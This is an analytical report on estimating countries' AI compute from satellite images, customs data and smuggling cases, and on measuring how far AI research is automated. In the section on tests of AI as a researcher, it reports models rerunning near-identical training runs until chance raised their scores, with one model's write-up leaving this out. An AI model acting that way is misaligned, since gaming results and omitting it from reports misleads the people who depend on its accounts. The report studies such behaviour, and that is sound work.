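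The numbers are at least consistent with each other. Dividing 170 MW by 113,000 chips gives about 1,500 watts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that servers, networks and other equipment multiply the power draw of a non-Nvidia chip by 1.74. That leaves about 860 watts for the chip itself, which anyone can compare with hardware specifications. The site would have taken about 11 per cent of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold in time to install them, which is a lot for one site but feasible.

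However, Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger. If the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger would have between 3 and 12 per cent of its computing capacity. Horinger is clearly much smaller, but the 7 per cent is only a rough estimate.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch's analysts once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they applied their cooling-tower formula to air-cooled condensers. Compute also depends on the type of chip, which satellites can't see because the chips are indoors. Nvidia's B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, so it provides more than three times as much compute as a 910C. Huawei probably wouldn't fill its own flagship with a competitor's chips, but other Chinese operators might. Outlook India's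 *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of the restricted chip family that includes the B200.

Construction at the site worked well as a leading indicator. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so satellite images could have given 20 months' notice. The only building under construction in August 2026 should open in early 2028 and raise the total to 141,000 H100-equivalents. This evidence doesn't show how much of the capacity the PLA could use, and the campus probably serves many customers.

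### Two countries' records of the same trade

One country's exports are another country's imports, so analysts can compare the two sets of customs records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) does this for computer servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

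Such records never match exactly. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values usually do not, but even a 10 per cent difference would explain only $60 million. Goods shipped in December may arrive in January. If a whole month of China's recorded imports fell outside Malaysia's two-year window, that would explain another $160 million or so. Together, these two causes leave about $3 billion unexplained.

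Indirect shipping is a more serious innocent explanation for the gap. Customs services generally record imports by country of origin, but exports by the last destination they know of. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it on to China. China records an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records an export to Singapore, even if everyone reports honestly. An analyst can test this explanation by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to account for the gap.

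Smuggling would also explain why the Chinese figure is higher. An exporter evading US controls has a reason to mislabel the goods, while the Chinese buyer has much less to hide from Chinese customs. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers falsely declared as electric components before re-export. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that in June 2026 inspectors found 72 AI servers, worth about $180,000 each, in the airport's free trade zone, awaiting shipment to another Asian country. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent nearly 18,000 servers.

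That conversion assumes that every missing server contained advanced AI chips, which customs data cannot confirm because its categories group expensive AI servers with ordinary computers. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.9 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent in a year. Those computers might have gone to Malaysia's own new data centres, or dealers might have sent them on to China. The trade gap is good evidence of some diversion but a poor measure of how much. Estimates of total smuggling need other evidence too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate equal to about a third of China's compute.

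Individual shipping records have the opposite weakness. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it could be more confident about what the shipments contained, but it would have missed any chips that smugglers had mislabelled.

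### Documents and video

Company filings can reveal owners, investments and large customers. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS traced its ownership through a network of companies and found owners who may have ties to China. These ties are uncertain because a registered owner can hold shares for somebody else. Sales catalogues are weaker evidence. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that offer to send restricted Nvidia chips to Russia, but a dealer can advertise chips it does not have.

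Technical papers sometimes include details that satellite images can't show. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", for example, states that the model was trained on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. But authors choose what to disclose, and results that look good in a paper may fail in the field. Patents describe inventions more precisely, but patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing and keep defence patents secret. Patent counts are also a poor measure of progress where universities reward staff for filing.

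Job advertisements appear sooner. A drone maker's advertisement for engineers to fit image-recognition software onto a Huawei chip, for example, would reveal a project, a supplier and perhaps a city. But the company may never fill the post, and recruiters often copy old advertisements, so several similar ones can describe a single vacancy.

Video from exercises and war can show weapons in use. Analysts work out where it was filmed by matching buildings, roads and ridgelines with satellite images, and estimate the time from shadows and weather. They also search for earlier copies, because people often repost old footage as new. The open-source group Oryx used photographs and videos to count equipment losses in Ukraine one by one. Its total is a minimum because some losses are never recorded. Video also over-represents success, since units prefer to publish their hits, and it can be staged.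 Even genuine footage of a drone striking a tank may not show whether software or a pilot guided the last few hundred metres. To attribute the strike to AI, an analyst needs further evidence, such as the drone's wreckage, its on-screen display or accounts from its crew.

### What remains hidden

Open sources reveal most about large physical objects and least about software, because satellites cannot photograph a software update. Outsiders can test a model that its developer has released, but not one that the developer keeps for itself or for the armed forces. Contracts or building work may point to a classified network, but not to which models run on it or whether commanders trust them.

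Open sources also miss some hardware. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The directory probably misses many sites below 100 MW, and Amazon's standard design is harder to spot because it has no obvious fans outside. Even when analysts have measured a site well, its tenants are often secret.

Rented capacity is especially hard to assign to a country. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Chips used this way never enter China, so they would not appear in Chinese customs records or in photographs of Chinese data centres. Epoch AI leaves rented capacity out of its smuggling estimate and notes that US rules generally allowed renting. On 16 November 2026 the United States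 issued rules requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Trade may now move to other countries, so a fall in shipments to Malaysia would not by itself mean that China was getting less compute.

### China's closed databases

China has made several of these methods harder for foreigners. In April 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, cut off many foreign institutions from its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time, the financial data company Wind stopped giving some foreign clients company-registry records. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American think-tank studies based on Chinese public sources, including work by CSET, had helped prompt the restrictions. A broader counter-espionage law followed in July 2023 and increased the risk for people in China who collect such material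 for foreigners.

Analysts now rely more on copies they saved earlier, commercial data vendors, and records from China's trading partners. Some Chinese records remain available. Epoch AI used a local government notice from September 2026 to date one of the Horinger buildings, and C4ADS found government records showing that universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Saved copies go out of date, however, and a data vendor's customers often cannot check how it matched two companies or what it left out.

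The closures can also cause false alarms. A warning list may include silence from leading researchers as a sign of secret work, but researchers can also seem to go silent because the analyst has lost access to a database. Before reporting the silence, the analyst should check whether those researchers still publish in foreign journals and attend conferences.

### What AI tools add

AI tools let a small team review far more material than it could before. They translate tenders and technical papers, compare new images with old ones and search thousands of documents for a company's name. Epoch AI uses them to find local permit databases and the exact addresses of data centres.

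AI tools make mistakes that look like ordinary findings. A language model may invent a document, merge two companies with similar names or drop a qualification in translation. If asked for the Horinger site's power, it might give any of four Epoch AI figures: 286 MW for four buildings at full capacity, 216 MW for the same four with some racks empty, 170 MW for the three in operation, or 351 MW for the site as projected for 2028. Software that sharpens satellite images can add fans that don't exist, so analysts should count fans in the original image.

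Searching whole countries automatically is harder still. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centres mainly conceptual, partly because they resemble other industrial buildings. Data centres are also rare, so false alerts can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a region has 100,000 large buildings, of which 100 are AI data centres, and a program detects 95 per cent of the data centres and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings. It will produce 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than one in eleven will be right. The program still saves a great deal of work, but only if people check its alerts against other evidence.

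### Rules for corroboration

Two reports are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Two independent reports then multiply the odds that the claim is true by nine, while a report and a copy of it multiply them by only three. Five rules help to distinguish independent reports from copies.

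1. Trace each report back to whoever observed the event. The story about the engineers with hard drives came from *The Wall Street Journal*. Fortune repeated it, and Malaysia's trade ministry said that it was checking. That makes three names but only one source.
2. Ask whether one mistake could have produced both reports. Epoch AI's article and directory entry on Horinger use the same cooling estimate, so they would be wrong together. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, it had six power estimates, some from direct reports and some from its cooling and chip models, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Their agreement is worth more because they rest on different evidence.
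3. Look for sources with different motives. Chinese and Malaysian customs officers work for different governments and receive declarations from different traders, so a comparison of their records can expose something that either side wanted to hide.
4. Match dates, places and quantities before deciding that two reports describe one event. Malaysian seizures announced in June and October 2026 were worth $12.9 million and $12.2 million. An analyst who looked only at the values could easily merge two shipments into one or count one shipment twice.
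5. Write down what would disprove the claim, and search for it as hard as for support. For the Malaysian trade gap, that means looking for the missing servers in Malaysia's exports to other countries before calling them smuggled.

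## Estimating national computing power and training runs

Satellite images can show how much compute one site holds, as they did at Horinger, but most of the world's AI chips sit in buildings that no outsider has measured. To estimate a country's total, analysts usually start with chip sales, because a few companies design most AI chips and the publicly traded ones report their revenue.

### From sales to a national stock

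Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* estimates how many chips of each type five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have sold, then converts the numbers into H100-equivalents by comparing 8-bit speeds. Worldwide sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if chips start operating one quarter after their sale, and 12 million if they take two.

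The next step is to assign chips to countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources for China.

| Source of compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Foreign cloud capacity | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
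| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Chip counts are misleading unless they are converted into computing power. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy US export rules, and about 116,000 of the earlier and much faster H800s. It bought nearly thirteen times as many H20s as H800s but got less than twice as much compute from them. The figure for Chinese-designed chips is probably too high, because it uses their rated speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, which probably reduces the compute they deliver in practice.

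ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips from its count. This has little effect on the total for now, because most of the stock is new. The oldest models in the count (Nvidia's A100 and A800 and AMD's MI250X) amount to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so scrapping all of them would lower the total by less than 4 per cent. Retirements will matter more once sales growth slows.

The range for the total is probably too wide, because it adds up the four lower ends and the four upper ends, which would be right only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to roughly 2.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents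 if officials counted 16-bit operations, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China, but half as many if they counted 8-bit operations.

### Why published shares differ

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute run from 5 to 15 per cent, mainly because analysts have counted different things.

| China's share | Period | What analysts counted | Question it answers |
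|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought legally | What do Chinese companies openly own? |
| About 10% | Since 2022 | Chips that reached China or came from its factories, by customs and production data | Where did the chips end up? |
| About 14% | Around the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk's total, including smuggled and rented chips | How much can Chinese companies use? |
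| 15% | May 2025 | Performance of known clusters of AI chips | Where are the big installations that outsiders know about? |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and the customs and cluster figures come from other Epoch AI databases. Smuggled and rented chips explain much of the gap between these figures. Five per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is about 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, raises the share to 8 or 9 per cent, and adding another million in rented capacity raises it to about 14 per cent.

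The cluster figure does not fit into this sum. It is older, and China's share by ownership has fallen over time. It also depends on which clusters outsiders have found. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound. But the database misses clusters in other countries too, so the true Chinese share could be above or below 15 per cent.

An analyst tracking the ratio of American to Chinese computing power needs to use the same measure throughout. The five largest American owners hold about 14 times as much compute as Chinese companies openly own. The ratio is about 7 to 1 by customs data and 5 to 1 by known clusters. Switching from ownership to clusters would make the American lead appear to shrink by more than half, enough to set off the alarm on the model warning list, even if neither country's stock of chips had changed.

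### How much smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examines both the chips that left the legal supply chain and the smuggled chips that dealers sold in China.

The first method begins with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90 per cent of that. Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other case, which accounts for 111,000, involves Megaspeed, the importer whose ownership C4ADS traced. Megaspeed appears to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it bought.

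Some of these chips may never have reached China, so the analysts discount each case. They assume that at least half of the Supermicro servers got through, and allow for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. They then divide the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have uncovered. Nobody knows this rate, so the analysts chose a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote gives the range as 10 to 60. They based these figures partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which they cite detection rates of 25 and 33 per cent.

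The result is a median of 530,000. A quarter of that is about 132,500, so the discounts have roughly the effect of believing 47 per cent of the alleged volume. Different detection rates give very different totals:

| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 reached China | Total if 47% did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,325,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 530,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 221,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 166,000 |

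Lowering the rate from 80 to 10 per cent multiplies the estimate by eight in either column. The estimate depends much more on the choice of rate than on whether the allegations are true.

The resale method, which follows CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, so it does not need a detection rate for smuggling itself. For 2024, the analysts assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Values near the logarithmic midpoints of those ranges, 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. The analysts also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which would raise the figure to nearly 150,000. After similar steps for 2025 and a conversion to H100-equivalents, the median for both years is 700,000.

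Epoch AI gives the first method more weight, yet its combined median of 660,000 is closer to the second because its model averages random draws from two distributions, each with a long tail of very high values. For example, if each method gave 500,000 two times in three and 2 million otherwise, each would have a median of 500,000, but the average of two independent draws would exceed 500,000 in five cases out of nine. The 90 per cent range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is therefore a better guide than the median. The two methods may also have counted some of the same chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A single indictment can change such estimates substantially. The Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

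The uncertainty about smuggling matters more for China's total than for the American lead. At the upper end of the range, smuggling supplied most of China's AI compute. But the five largest American owners hold about 14 million H100-equivalents, roughly ten times the Chinese total at the low end of the smuggling range and about five times at the high end.

### Growth and Huawei's output

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives a faster rate of 3.3 times a year, but that figure is for the total stock and covers a period that includes the surge of 2023. A country has to match this growth to keep its share of global computing power.

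Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, is not keeping up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. About 430,000 of them are 910Cs, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and the rest are newer 950s, each worth about half an H100. Together they equal about 860,000 H100s, close to the 880,000 in Epoch AI's own model. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each about a seventh as fast, so its output of computing power is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at most on Epoch AI's assumptions.

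The main bottleneck for Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Huawei's 910C chips use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If China smuggled in ten times as much memory as it makes, that figure would rise only to about 11 per cent.

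Imports could change China's position much faster than its factories can. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s are in storage in Hong Kong. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so by that measure these chips equal two thirds of Huawei's output for the year. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, partly because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American chips. An analyst who tracked only factory output would miss the effect if Beijing approved them.

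### What training runs reveal

A large training run shows that its developer can make thousands of chips work together on one problem for weeks, which a national chip total does not show. Analysts can estimate the size of a run in two ways, and they can compare the two for DeepSeek's V3 because the company published the necessary figures.

1. Count the arithmetic that the model requires. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
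2. Count the work that the chips could have done. The main stage took about 2.7 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed that would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The two results agree if the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, which is normal because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

Many developers of closed models publish neither set of figures, so analysts have to estimate training compute from the data centre's capacity. If Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents ran together for 90 days at a third of their peak speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 60 times as many as V3 needed. This is an upper limit, because the site has other customers. At the same rate, a run the size of V3 would occupy Horinger for less than two days, and satellites would not detect it.

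The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, although Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. The record for compute in one data centre has grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it has doubled every seven months, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. If training runs are still growing at the old rate, developers must be training for longer or linking several sites. A sudden need for fast connections between distant data centres would be one sign that they are linking sites.

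Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute in frontier training runs. The database would not include a model that an army trained in secret.

### How far Chinese models trail

Recent estimates of the lag range from three to nine months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) uses benchmark scores to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a longer gap for cybersecurity. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months as the United States restricts chips and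 American developers try to stop distillation. Even nine months would be only half the 18-month threshold on the model warning list. These comparisons leave out both sides' unreleased models.

Chinese models lag American ones by less than the gap in compute would suggest. If the largest training runs grow about 4.5 times a year, a developer with a seventh of the compute should be about 15 months behind. Chinese developers may have shortened the lag through distillation and efficient algorithms. American compute is also less concentrated than the national total implies. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped American developers used less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for tasks such as ranking advertisements and recommending videos. Whatever the explanation, a change in the compute ratio is a poor guide to how much the gap in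 model capabilities will widen.

### Who owns, hosts and uses the chips

Commercial compute is used as a measure of military potential because it is the part of a country's computing power that outsiders can count. The result can depend on whether chips are assigned to countries by ownership, location, use or access. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, with the American company Oracle. A count by owner would assign Oracle's chips there to the United States, a count by location to Malaysia and a count by user to China, while a count by access would depend on who can cut ByteDance off.

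The United States has begun to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that in 2027 installed computing power in the United States will be 6 times what Chinese firms can use at home and abroad, or 12 times with strict enforcement of limits on renting and smuggling and an end to H200 licences.

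Such a doubling would cross the threshold for compute on the warning list, but analysts could infer little from it about a war in the next year or two. The PLA is unlikely to run its command systems on rented chips that an enemy could switch off. Estimates of what China could use during a war over Taiwan should therefore exclude all 600,000 to 1.8 million of foreign cloud capacity, which lowers ChinaTalk's median from 2.8 to 1.8 million. That capacity should still count in estimates of how good China's models will be when the war starts.

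ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that distance should not be a barrier to training, and that Chinese limits on exporting user data are probably a bigger one. The reader's argument about distance is stronger, because chips in training exchange data mostly with their neighbours and the engineers can be anywhere. A more serious physical limit is that the rented chips are scattered among many sites.

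### What military tasks need

Neither country publishes the total compute its armed forces use, but rough calculations based on illustrative assumptions show how much the need varies between tasks.

Training a drone to recognize vehicles takes very little computing power. Suppose its software performs 50 billion operations per image in use and three times as many in training, and that it trains on a million images, each shown 100 times. The total is 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak speed would finish in about 14 hours. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than 200,000 times as many operations. Collecting and labelling a million images of real vehicles, some of them camouflaged, would be much harder than obtaining the chip.

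Weight and battery power limit how much computing a drone can carry. A small guidance chip that performs 10 trillion 8-bit operations a second has about a two-hundredth of the H100's speed. A million drones with one such chip each would carry about 5,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026. The national totals exclude these chips because they cover chips for data centres.

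Running many AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, takes far more computing power. A model the size of V3 performs about 74 billion operations for each token it generates, so an agent running at 50 tokens a second needs 3.7 trillion operations a second. An H100 that achieves 10 per cent of its peak speed could run about 27 such agents, and Horinger could run about 2 million. With larger models, both could run fewer agents.

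H100-equivalents are a poor unit for measuring capacity to run AI agents, because writing text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running models, so China's 1.5 million H20s add more capacity to run agents than the national total in H100-equivalents reflects.

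### When commercial compute is a fair proxy

National compute is a bad predictor of success with drones. According to customs data, the United States and China have about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, and all other countries, including Russia and Ukraine, share the remaining 18 per cent. Yet most of the combat evidence on AI-guided drones comes from the Russian and Ukrainian armies, whose results depend on cheap parts, radio links, explosives and operators who learn quickly. National compute is also a poor indicator once an army has enough compute for a task, as US forces apparently did for target processing in the campaign against Iran.

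The proxy works best where the product is digital and more attempts bring more success. In cyber operations, a country with ten times as many agents can search ten times as much code for flaws, or search the same code more thoroughly. It can use what it finds without first building a factory or training a brigade. Automated AI research is similar, since agents can propose and test many ideas in parallel, although the experiments also need chips.

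Even in cyber attack and automated research, the relevant quantity is the compute a government can direct to the task in time. A country's total commercial compute is only an upper limit on what its government could requisition at home. An analyst should treat a large change in that limit as a reason to look for military users in these two fields, but should give it very little weight when assessing drones and munitions.

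## Measuring how far AI research is automated

AI developers now use their own models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up progress, a country that leads by a few months could pull much further ahead before either side has changed its weapons or training. AI research automation is therefore one of the earliest indicators of a shift in the military balance, but also one of the hardest to measure, because most of the evidence is inside a few companies.

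### How a lead of months could widen

The argument has four steps.

1. AI systems take over part of the work of improving AI, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. Developers therefore finish a better model sooner than they would have done without this help.
3. The better model does more of the research, or does it better, so the next improvement also comes sooner.
4. The developer with the best model gets the most help and pulls away from its rivals.

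It is safer to measure the gap between two AI developers in months of progress at the old pace than in calendar time, because a speed-up by the leader can barely register in calendar time at first. Suppose a Chinese developer is nine months behind an American one, and the American developer doubles its pace while the Chinese developer does not. A year later, the gap has grown to 21 months of progress at the old pace, but the Chinese developer's newest model matches one that the American developer had only ten and a half months earlier. The gap would pass the 18-month threshold on the model warning list after nine months if measured in progress, but only after 27 months if measured in calendar time.

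The main objection is that experiments need scarce compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Whitfill and Wu, who argue that compute and researchers' labour are complements in frontier experiments, so more of one achieves little without more of the other. For example, if a team spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, AI that did everything else instantly would only double its pace.

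AI could loosen the limit that compute places on research by finding ways to run experiments with less of it. But if compute determines how much a developer gains from automated researchers, the United States gains more than China because it has several times as much compute. Limited compute is therefore a good reason to doubt explosive progress, but a weaker reason to doubt that the American lead could grow.

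The other objection is that a better model does not by itself increase military power. Factories still have to build weapons and units have to train with them, so a runaway lead in AI research might take years to affect most kinds of war. Cyber operations are the main exception, because their weapons are software. The delay gives warning analysts time to look for signs that the armed forces are using the new models.

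### Fourteen ways to measure automation

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. The table sorts them into three groups and adds what someone outside the company could observe.

| Group | Metric | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Scores on AI research tasks | Scores of released models |
| | Results of people, AI, and people with AI on the same tasks | The same, after paying experts to take part |
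| | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Rough estimates |
| | Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch | Nothing |
| | Misbehaviour in tests, such as cheating | Behaviour of released models |
| Practice inside companies | Staff views on how much AI helps | What the company publishes |
| | AI's part in major decisions | Almost nothing |
| | How researchers spend their time | Almost nothing |
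| | Defects in work that AI produced | Defects in open-source projects |
| | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Incidents that the company reports |
| Organizational data | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Approximate headcount, from sites such as LinkedIn |
| | Split of compute between uses | Rough estimates from spending |
| | Capital share of research spending | Total research spending, if the company is listed |
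| | Actions that AI may take without approval | What the company publishes |

Four of the metrics (sabotage, misbehaviour, defects and subversion) concern only whether people can still oversee the work. The others can help show how much of the work AI does, or how fast AI is improving.

Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. A developer that spends $6 billion on compute for research, $3 billion on staff and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 60 per cent. The share should rise as AI replaces human work. But if the same developer doubled its compute budget to pay for one enormous training run, its share would rise to 75 per cent without any automation. An analyst therefore also needs to know what the compute was used for.

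How an AI developer divides its computing power helps show how far it has automated its research. Developers use chips to train models, run experiments, serve customers and run AI agents for their own researchers. If the agents' share grows, especially compared with the customers' share, the developer is probably automating more research, although slow sales or more efficient software could also change the split. Companies guard these figures closely, and satellite images cannot reveal them.

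How researchers spend their time would be more direct evidence. Software could sort what appears on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. A shift from writing code to directing and checking AI would be a strong sign of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff may not want their screens monitored.

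Headcount is the easiest of these measures to observe, but perhaps also the easiest to misread. A company might employ fewer researchers because AI is doing their work or because it is short of money. Automation can also increase hiring at first, because researchers become more valuable while they are still needed for the steps AI cannot do. Headcount may therefore start to fall only when automation is nearly complete, which would be too late for a warning.

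Any measure of the share of work done by AI can understate how much research has sped up. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the pace rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). Automating half the work doubles the pace, automating 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 95 per cent makes it twenty times as fast. The step from 90 to 95 per cent would look small on a chart, even though it doubles the pace. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics lag, since they record automation that has already happened. Capability tests are the most likely to be leading indicators.

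### Tests of AI as a researcher

Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. The recent human method, which neither model had seen, trains an AI to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

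Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent, but its method slowed training considerably, and the small improvement seems to have come from techniques it already had access to. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Both identified in their reasoning that this would inflate the results, but Sol's write-up did not mention this. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper but still could not match its result.

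This is one successful method from one paper, and many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to match it. The result is therefore better evidence that AI cannot yet do this reliably than that AI is far worse than a typical researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less tightly defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting changes in tables of data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra chip time to write a paper on each question. The original authors graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

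The two agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck on errors. But they lacked judgment. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both tested promising ideas on small datasets and dropped them too soon. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

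The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own views on how to answer the questions, which may have made them harsher. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. The agents also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a shortage of compute did not hold them back in this test. The compute objection may matter more once models have better judgment.

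Newer models have not clearly fixed the problem. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models did Epoch AI's own work tasks to the standard it sets for an employee.

AI can speed up human researchers. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of this by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also used a task with a clear score, the kind of task on which AI tends to do best.

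### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long the experts take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For example, a model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take people eight hours has a time horizon of eight hours, however quickly it works.

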